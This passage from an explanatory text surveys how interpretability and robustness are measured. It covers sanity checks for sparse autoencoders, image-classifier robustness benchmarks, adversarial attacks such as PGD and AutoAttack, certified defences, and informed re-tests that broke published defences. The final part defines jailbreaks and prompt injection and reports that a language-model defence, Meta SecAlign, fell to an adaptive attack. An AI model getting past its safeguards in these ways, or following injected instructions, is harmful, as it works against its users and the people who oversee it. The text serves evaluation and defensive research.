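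*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the experiment and found that every method that left the gradients unmodified gave different explanations when the network's weights were randomized. These methods included a version of SHAP, the method that Thieme and colleagues used. This is mildly reassuring about the mpox maps, but it does not show that they are faithful.

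### Sparse autoencoders on a scrambled language model

A heat map shows which inputs mattered, but not what the network computed from them. To learn that, researchers must interpret the network's internal activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

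A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. Researchers run a large amount of text through a language model and record the activations at one layer, a list of numbers $x$ for each token (a word or part of a word). The autoencoder's encoder converts $x$ into a much longer list $z$, most of whose entries are zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original from the few that are not:

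$$\hat{x}=\sum_j z_j d_j + b.$$

Each entry $z_j$ is the strength of one feature, $d_j$ is that feature's direction among the activations, and $b$ is a constant. A common way to train the autoencoder is to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. The setting $\lambda$ controls the balance between them.

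The features have no names, and there are too many for people to inspect. A language model therefore reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a description, such as "terms related to measurements". A language model then uses only the description to guess which new passages activate the feature. The automated interpretability score is the accuracy of these guesses, and random guessing would score 0.5. This resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's prediction task, with a language model in place of the person and one feature in place of the whole network.

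Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, calculated such scores for the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained separate autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
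- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output)
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which every token received a new random vector each time it appeared

In the main test, the judge received a passage with certain tokens marked and had to decide whether they were the ones that activated the feature. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the judge by AUROC.

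For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones only in smaller models. The 16 example features from the largest trained model scored between 0.625 and 0.993, and the 16 from the control scored between 0.393 and 0.565. In one of the random networks, a feature that responded to the word "record" scored 0.969.

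A random network can have a "record" feature because the word always enters the network as the same vector. The layers scramble that vector, but consistently enough for an autoencoder to detect it, and "responds to the word 'record'" is an easy description to test. The control removes this consistency, and its features become impossible to describe. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as expected if features became more abstract, but not in the random ones. One feature in the trained model responded to numbers used as identifiers, such as the number in a street address, and scored 0.957 although it covered many different tokens. An average score does not distinguish that kind of feature from one like "record".

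The two randomisation experiments support different conclusions. Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations, and a map that stays the same when the weights change cannot be describing the weights. Heap and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for every version of the network, so the features differed and only their scores were alike. A description of a feature in a random network can be correct, and they accept that the autoencoder may be faithfully describing the simple things such a network does. Their result therefore weakens the score as evidence that researchers have found what a model learned, but it doesn't show that autoencoders fail to find it. In an earlier chess study that they cite, autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

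Researchers still use the score. *Sparse Transformer*, published in October 2026, describes a language model designed to have understandable neurons. Its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.565 to 0.667 for neurons in three ordinary networks. The difference is too large to be noise, so the design makes neurons easier to describe. Scoring the same design with random weights would help show how much of the improvement comes from what the model learned.

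### Deleting what an explanation names

If an explanation correctly identifies a word or feature as important, deleting it should change the result. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two such measures for inputs. Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction changes when the tester removes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency is how little it changes when the tester keeps only those parts. Suppose a model gives a film review a 90% chance of being positive, and a heat map highlights the word "superb". If the probability falls to 30% without "superb" and is 85% with "superb" alone, the heat map does well on both measures.

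These measures assume that each part of the input contributes independently. If the review also contains "wonderful", and either word alone is enough to produce the prediction, deleting "superb" will change little even though the model used it. Deletion can also make a word seem more important than it is, because a review with words missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone.

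Testers can delete internal features too. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight measures of sparse autoencoders, two of which involve deleting features. In one, testers train a simple classifier to recognise professions from activations, using biased data in which, for example, all the doctors are men, so the classifier learns to rely partly on gender. They then delete the few autoencoder features most associated with gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. In the other, they delete the features for one category, such as a profession, and check whether a classifier for that category becomes less accurate while those for other categories do not.

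Both measures show whether an autoencoder keeps concepts apart, but neither runs the language model again to test whether it uses the autoencoder's features. RAVEL, another SAEBench measure, replaces some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", puts the altered activations back into the model and lets it continue. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. This is stronger evidence that the features affect behavior, but it covers only facts for which the tester already knows what should change and what should stay the same.

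Karvonen and colleagues applied SAEBench to more than 200 autoencoders and found that better scores on the usual training measures did not reliably lead to better results on other measures. The Matryoshka design reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than others but separated concepts much better. Simpler methods outperformed autoencoders on several tasks.

### Scrambled autoencoders and known answers

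In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. In a "frozen decoder" version, they fixed the feature directions $d_j$ at random values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions started at random and could move only a limited distance. Versions of this kind scored 0.87 for automated interpretability and 0.73 on RAVEL, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72.

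These results are less bad for autoencoders than they seem, because the closest matches generally came from the soft-frozen version, which let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees. Gemma 2 2B, the main language model in the study, has 2,304 activations at each layer, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always close to a right angle. A direction that can turn 37 degrees towards something useful can therefore learn a lot. With a fully frozen decoder, the RAVEL score was only 0.57 to 0.62, and the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58, so learned directions matter, although the usual scores reflect this only weakly.

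Sparse probing was the exception. This measure picks the single feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and trains a simple classifier on it. At one setting, the fully frozen decoder and a trained one both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers also test autoencoders on artificial data whose features they chose. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best found 43%. Almost all the features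 that the autoencoders found were common ones.

Researchers can also use known answers to test the benchmarks. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the measures now in SAEBench, partly with a set of 16,384 artificial features arranged in hierarchies like those of real concepts. Both deletion measures did badly. When they deleted 500 features, the scores fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoder worse. When many features were deleted, worse autoencoders tended to score higher on the measure based on gender and professions.

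The automated interpretability score was very repeatable. Chanin ran it five times on one autoencoder and estimated that a difference of 0.016 between two single runs would usually be real. But Heap and colleagues' experiment shows that a score can be repeatable without measuring what people hope it measures. The artificial features can't be used to check what the automated interpretability score measures, since they have no meaning in ordinary language to describe.

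The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but even this had trouble telling similar autoencoders apart. Chanin also trained four variants of one design three times each, and on several other measures each round of training produced a different winner. A small improvement on a single run is therefore weak evidence that a new autoencoder is better. Artificial data are built on the assumption that activations are sums of a few separate features. If real networks store some information differently, an autoencoder could score perfectly on the artificial data and still misdescribe a language model.

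### Asking people to predict the model

Doshi-Velez and Kim's prediction task comes closest to measuring whether a person understands a model. People see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct. In a harder version, they also see the output and must identify a change to the input that would alter it.

Such an experiment needs a comparison group that sees no explanations and enough cases in which the model is wrong. Thieme and colleagues' network was right about 90% of the time on held-out images, so a doctor who diagnosed every photograph correctly would predict the network's answers about 90% of the time without knowing anything about how it works. Photographs of orf, which the network often mistakes for mpox, would be a much better test.

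Many studies instead measure whether people do their own task better with explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg show how this can go wrong with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model only when the highlighted words looked sensible. These unfaithful explanations would improve users' decisions despite having nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

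Asking people to predict the model's answers is a better test of understanding, but it can also miss unfaithful explanations. Someone who has noticed that the network confuses orf with mpox can predict many of its mistakes without knowing what causes them. People may also predict badly from a faithful explanation if it is too long or technical for them, so a poor result does not necessarily mean that the explanation is wrong.

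### Whether explanations carry over to new data

People will use a flexible model on tasks and texts that were not used to explain it. An explanation that is correct for the original data may be wrong for new data, and there are several reasons to expect this problem with sparse autoencoders.

Sparse probing selects a feature because it fits a labelled dataset. With so many features to choose from, the match may be a coincidence, and a coincidental match is likely to fail on a different dataset. Korznikov and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Heindrich and colleagues, as evidence that autoencoders generalize poorly across tasks. Chanin cites Kantamneni and colleagues among those who question how well autoencoders compare with supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples.

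A feature can also have a misleading label. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues describe a problem called absorption, in which a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" responds to 95% of such words and ignores the rest. The autoencoder represents the missing words with more specific features instead, because this lets it use fewer features at a time. The label "starts with S" would pass most tests but fail on a text full of the missing words. If autoencoders for real models also find mainly common features, they will miss rare ones in specialised fields that their training text hardly covered.

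Fine-tuning adds a different problem. It changes the model's weights, so an autoencoder trained on the old activations may not fit the new ones. Developers can check whether the autoencoder still rebuilds the activations accurately, but the experiments with artificial features show that it can do this fairly well while missing most of the features. If the model learns from its prompt instead, the old autoencoder is still usable in principle, but the new task may produce activations unlike any the autoencoder was trained on.

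Explanations can also help people foresee where a model will fail. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. This was accurate for the hospital records it had learned from, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed such treatment, those patients would get less of it, and the prediction would no longer hold. Testing the model on the old records would not reveal this problem, but a doctor who could see that the model linked asthma to lower risk would spot it immediately.

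## Measuring robustness: one image classifier, several scores

Flaws like the one in Lipton's pneumonia model can stay hidden until the data change. A robustness test changes the data and then measures the classifier's accuracy. Researchers change the data in very different ways, so a classifier can do well on one kind of test and get almost everything wrong on another.

Most of this research uses two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet's standard task has 1,000 categories, while CIFAR-10 has ten, such as horses and ships, in images of 32 by 32 pixels. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, correctly labels about 76% of ImageNet's test images after ordinary training.

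### Fresh photographs

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for both collections by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet they took photographs from Flickr, the original source, that people had uploaded in a similar period, and paid workers on the same online marketplace to check the labels. Every classifier they tried did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The new ImageNet accuracies lay close to a straight line,

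$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%,$$

which puts ResNet-50 at about 64%.

Chance cannot explain the drop, because with 10,000 new images it would move a score by only about one point either way. The results also don't fit overtuning, a more plausible explanation given that developers had spent nearly a decade choosing settings that did well on the old test images. Overtuning should have hurt the newest models most, but they generally lost less than older ones, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the original accuracies returned almost exactly. A classifier can therefore lose 12 points because of small choices about which photographs to keep, even when the people choosing are trying to change nothing.

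### Blur, noise and snow

Other tests damage existing photographs. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test images, including blur, fog, snow, electronic noise and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at strength $s$. The corruption error is

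$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, adjusts for how difficult each corruption is, since fog usually hides more than a change in brightness does. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE), and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. ResNet-50 makes 57% as many errors as AlexNet when the brightness changes, but 89% as many when the image looks as if it is behind frosted glass.

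The mCE mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy. On clean images ResNet-50 makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so a score of 76.7 means that corruption reduced its lead. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative corruption error, subtracting each network's error on clean images before dividing. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 80% and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to 61.4%. ResNet-50's ordinary corruption error is 61.4/80, or 77%, which looks like a clear improvement. Its relative corruption error is 37.5/36.5, or 103%, because its error rose slightly more than AlexNet's. By the relative measure, robustness to corruption had hardly changed between AlexNet and the ResNets, and may have declined.

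### Accuracy beyond what accuracy predicts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, dealt with the same problem for photographs that nobody had altered. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a new test set and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model still gets more images right, but it lost 14 points, and the other lost 5. To separate robustness from accuracy, they defined effective robustness as

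$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ is the new accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy typically reach. With Recht and colleagues' line as a rough $\beta$, a classifier that scores 76% on the old ImageNet test and 66% on the new one has an effective robustness of nearly two points.

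Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. On freshly collected datasets, most techniques for improving robustness gave an effective robustness of about zero. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, but their gains were small. One trained on 11,000 categories gained 2.1 points, and some trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. More data did not always help, as a network trained on 300 million images scored −0.23.

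A technique can also raise effective robustness while making a model worse, if it lowers accuracy on both tests but lowers the standard score more. Taori and colleagues therefore calculate relative robustness, which is the accuracy on the new test with the technique minus the accuracy without it. On a test for mistakes among nearly identical video frames, models trained to resist attack had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But this training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on the same test by an average of 8.5 points.

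### The average change and the worst one

Adversarial examples do far more damage than random changes of the same size, and arithmetic shows why.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 1,024 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. A very simple classifier could multiply each number by a weight of either $+1/\sqrt{3072}$ or $-1/\sqrt{3072}$ and add the results. It would label the image "horse" if the total is positive and "ship" if it is negative. Suppose each number then changes by 8/255. This is 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, and it is hard to see.

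If the changes go up or down at random, most of their effects cancel. The total moves by a standard deviation of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072\cdot\frac{1}{3072}} \approx 0.03.$$

If an attacker instead raises every number that has a positive weight and lowers every number that has a negative one, nothing cancels, and the total moves by

$$3072\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{3072}}\cdot\frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74.$$

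The worst change is about 55 times as large as a typical random one. For an image with a total of 0.5, a random change would have to be 16 standard deviations from the average to alter the answer, which practically never happens. The attacker can alter the answer by changing each number by less than 3/255. The ratio grows with image size, doubling when an image has four times as many numbers.

Deep networks show the same gap, although they aren't linear. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe it geometrically, with a boundary between two labels that is far from a given image in most random directions but very close in a few. In the benchmark *PRBench* (2025), classifiers with ordinary training kept high scores under random changes but got practically nothing right under attack.

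### Attacks and adversarial training

To attack a real network, a tester has to find the right direction. The standard method, projected gradient descent or PGD, starts from an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and repeatedly adjusts an alteration $\delta$ so as to increase the loss:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{proj}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y))\big).$$

The gradient shows whether raising each number would increase the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection brings any change that exceeds the limit back within it. For the linear classifier, a single large step finds the worst change. A deep network's gradient varies with the input, so testers take many small steps but can never be sure they have found the worst change.

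Adversarial training builds this search into learning. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big],$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low average loss on the images as they are. Here the weights must give a low average loss on the worst version of each image. The algorithm holds the weights still while it alters a batch of images, then adjusts the weights to do better on the altered batch, and starts again. Because the new weights have different weak points, it has to search again for every batch. With the usual ten steps of PGD, each round costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one.

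### AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack that testers have tried within a stated limit. A stronger attack can only lower it, so a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

PGD is sometimes weak for trivial reasons. If a developer multiplies all of a network's scores by 1,000, its answers don't change, because the highest score is still the highest. But the probability of the chosen label then rounds to exactly 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this with a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly all of its gradient entries were zero, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

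Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the classifier's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random alterations and keeps those that help. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models.

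RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It also accepts lower scores from attacks designed for a particular defence, because developers might adapt their defences to AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from the leaderboard. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models tested at the 8/255 limit classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The 30 ImageNet models, tested at a smaller limit of 4/255, average 73.1% on unaltered images and 46.7% under AutoAttack.

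### Certificates

A failed attack does not prove that no successful alteration exists. Huang distinguishes between whether an error exists near an image and whether a particular procedure can reach it. A certificate addresses the first question by mathematically guaranteeing that the label stays the same for every alteration up to a certain size, or radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at that radius.

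One type of certificate uses a limit on how fast a network's scores can change. In the linear example, the squares of the weights add up to 1, so moving an image by a distance $r$ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) changes the total by at most $r$. An image with a total of 0.5 therefore keeps its label within a radius of 0.5. More generally, if a score $f(x)$ changes by at most $K$ times the distance, the certified radius is $|f(x)|/K$.

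For a deep network, multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a valid $K$, but often a uselessly large one. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the product is 1,024, even if no image ever triggers the maximum in all ten. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by building a network from operations that never increase distances, such as rotations and shifts of the image's features. Their best results are:

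| Images | Certified radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The 81.7% can't be compared directly with the 75.28% under AutoAttack, because the limits on how much an image can be changed are very different. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, about 12 times the radius of 36/255.

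Randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, asks the classifier to label each copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has probability $p$, above one half, the vote cannot change within a radius of

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33$, or 1.16.

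The formula comes from the least favourable arrangement of labels, in which a flat boundary separates the noisy copies the classifier labels "horse" from the rest. If 99% of the copies fall on the "horse" side, the original image is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary moves the noisy copies with it, but more than half of them stay on the "horse" side until the image itself reaches the boundary, so "horse" still wins the vote. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits this guarantee to Cohen and colleagues (2019).

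Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a deep network, so a tester estimates it from a sample of noisy copies, and the certificate holds only with high probability. Even if all 1,000 copies in a sample receive the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to about 1.23. More copies allow a larger radius but take longer. A 2026 method, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replaces much of the sampling with calculation and is nearly ten times as fast.

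More noise also increases the radius for a given $p$, but it makes the images harder to recognise, so $p$ falls. Classifiers therefore need training on noisy images too. In one comparison from the 2026 study, which used a different measure of distance, an older smoothing method certified 60.4% of CIFAR-10 images with such training and 12.8% without it. Alternatively, a separate network can remove the noise before the images reach the classifier.

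### Different tests, different winners

The models' ranking barely changed when Recht and colleagues tested them on new photographs, but it is much less stable across other tests. Each row below shows two models that rank in opposite order on two tests.

| Models | One test | Another test |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 and ResNet-18 | Errors on clean ImageNet images: 27.6% and 30.2% | mCE: 88.9 and 84.7 |
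| WideResNet-50-2 and XCiT-S12, both adversarially trained | ImageNet accuracy under PGD: 48.4% and 46.0% | Under AutoAttack: 42.4% and 43.1% |
| LipNeXt and AOL, without extra training data | CIFAR-10 certified accuracy at 36/255: 73.2% and 64.0% | At 108/255: 43.3% and 49.0% |

The middle row comes from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which tested the models on 1,000 images. WideResNet-50-2 and XCiT-S12 differ by only seven images under AutoAttack, so the reversal could be due to chance. But switching from PGD to the stronger AutoAttack lowered WideResNet-50-2's score by six points and XCiT-S12's by about three, so PGD overstated the robustness of WideResNet-50-2 much more.

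In a broader study, Taori and colleagues took models that used a robustness technique or extra training data and compared their effective robustness on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet photographs with their scores on artificial tests. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks. Robust accuracy under attack therefore adds practically nothing to what ordinary accuracy already predicts about a model's performance on new photographs.

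Resistance to attack helps with some natural changes. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points, and its accuracy was 5.7 points higher than without adversarial training. But protection against one kind of attack may not extend to another. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalist++* that training against attacks that limit the change to each number usually weakens resistance to attacks that limit the total distance.

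### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Adversarially trained classifiers usually do worse on unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) argued that some tasks make this unavoidable. Suppose a classifier can use one strong clue, worth +1 or −1, that is right 95% of the time. It can also use 10,000 weak clues, each of which leans towards the correct answer by only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak clues reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 makes the weak clues lean the other way, and their average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift is too small to flip the strong clue, which is still right 95% of the time. A classifier for this task therefore can't have both nearly perfect ordinary accuracy and 95%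 accuracy under attack.

The main question is whether photographs resemble this task. Yang and colleagues (2020) reported in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that in common image collections, pictures from different categories differ too much for the usual attacks to make them identical. A classifier could therefore, in principle, be both accurate and robust, even if current training methods don't find one.

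The effect of adversarial training on accuracy on clean images depends on the limit and the type of network. *RobustART* (2021) used a limit of only 0.5/255. This improved the accuracy of transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, but reduced that of convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. At the usual limits, transformers lose accuracy too. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained three sizes of the XCiT transformer with and without adversarial training. The ordinary versions scored between 80.4% and 82.7% on ImageNet, and the study reports a loss of about 10% from adversarial training.

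Bunzel compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones on a larger scale. On average, the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255 are 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, but part of that gap comes from older or weaker designs. The gap is 7.6 points when the models are compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 8.5 points in the same comparison on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure may still understate the loss in accuracy, because the ordinary networks were trained with an old recipe although better ones exist. Two robust models are more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.4 points each, but one of them is an ImageNet model, and the old recipe could explain its lead.

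Several methods reduce the loss of accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, reaches 95.2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 4.3 points below the best ordinary classifier. Wang and colleagues train one copy of a network on ordinary images and another on attacked ones, and regularly average their weights. With present methods, classifiers that resist attacks at the usual limits are nearly always less accurate on unaltered images. The artificial task proves that such a conflict is possible but does not show how much of the loss on photographs is unavoidable.

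### How far scale helps

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) found that larger networks were more accurate after adversarial training, and suggested that even larger ones with better training might eliminate the loss of accuracy entirely. Later results are less encouraging and vary with the test used.

Scale clearly helps with image changes that aren't tailored to a particular model. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on random alterations, masks, added objects, ImageNet-C and artistic renditions. They measured how often a change made a model fail on an image it had previously got right. This failure rate fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size and about 3 for every tenfold increase in training data. Larger models also tended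 to have more data, so these figures don't cleanly separate the two effects. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a failure rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on roughly 155 times as much data came close but did not beat it, which suggests that selecting images carefully can matter more than using more of them.

Certified accuracy also improves with network size. When Hu and colleagues made each layer of their network four times as wide, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 on 400 of ImageNet's categories rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers also helped at first, but going from 32 to 128 layers raised certified accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

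Tailored attacks are harder to withstand. Bartoldson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of many sizes on up to hundreds of millions of artificial images and fitted formulas to the results. Their largest classifier reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous best. The leading model in Bunzel's 2026 analysis is less than two points higher. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with the same methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time.

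The predicted ceiling may reflect flaws in the test as well as limits of the networks. Three members of the team examined the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best classifier, and GPT-4 labelled them too. The team judged 727 of them invalid because the alteration had left no recognisable object or had turned the object into something else. If people could label all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. That estimate depends on very few people, and the attack had targeted the network rather than them. Still, a classifier should not have to give an image its original label when the original object is no longer recognisable. Without the 727 invalid images, the same network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

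## Measuring security: published defences tested again by informed attackers

A defence is any change to a model, or any addition around it, meant to stop attacks. Its inventors are usually the first to test it, and robust accuracy depends on which attacks the tester tries. In three studies, from 2018, 2020 and 2025, researchers attacked batches of published defences again, knowing how they worked, and most of the defences failed. This result was already familiar in 2019, when Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warned in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers soon refute most papers proposing a defence.

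### Image classifiers, 2018 and 2020

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine methods for resisting or detecting adversarial examples, all accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which give PGD no useful direction to follow but do not remove the images that fool the network. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. One of the six resizes and pads each image at random, and its developers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible".

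The two defences that survived were both forms of adversarial training. The standard version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of about 8/255. The other scored only 15% at half that limit, close to the 16% its developers had claimed, so their test was sound even though the defence was weak.

More developers then began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. Almost no defences came with such a test in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, picked 13 recent defences from three major conferences and circumvented every one. The developers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. Many of the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence,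 without considering what their own defence required.

The table compares some of the earlier results with those of the re-tests, including one from the 2025 study of language models. Higher accuracy and detection are better for the defender, as is lower attack success.

| Defence | Re-test | Measure | Earlier result | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing and padding images at random | 2018 | Accuracy | 32.8% | 0% |
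| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a second network | 2018 | Accuracy | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding of pixel values, plus adversarial training | 2018 | Accuracy | 80% | 30% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest activations, plus adversarial training | 2020 | Accuracy | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Detecting attacks by how an image reacts to noise | 2020 | Attacks detected | 71.4% | 0% |
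| Meta SecAlign, which trains a language model on known kinds of attack | 2025 | Attack success | 2% | 96% |

Adversarial training works better without thermometer encoding or k-Winners-Take-All. Both defences weaken the attacks used in training, so the network learns to resist only weak attacks.

Readers can sometimes spot a weak test from the published numbers. The tests of one defence for handwritten digits allowed attacks to change each pixel's brightness by up to half the full range, which is enough to turn every digit into the same grey square. Any competent attack should then push accuracy to zero, or close to it. The attacks used did not, so they were too weak to provide evidence that the classifier was good.

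Tramèr and colleagues claim that the original tests of the 13 defences were inadequate, but not that the ideas behind the defences are worthless. They also found that no single attack would have beaten all 13, and conclude that adaptive testing cannot be fully automated. A standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack is therefore a minimum test, which a defence has to pass before a tailored test is worthwhile.

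### Language models, 2025

Attacks on language models come in two main kinds. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, for which the attacker achieves their goal.

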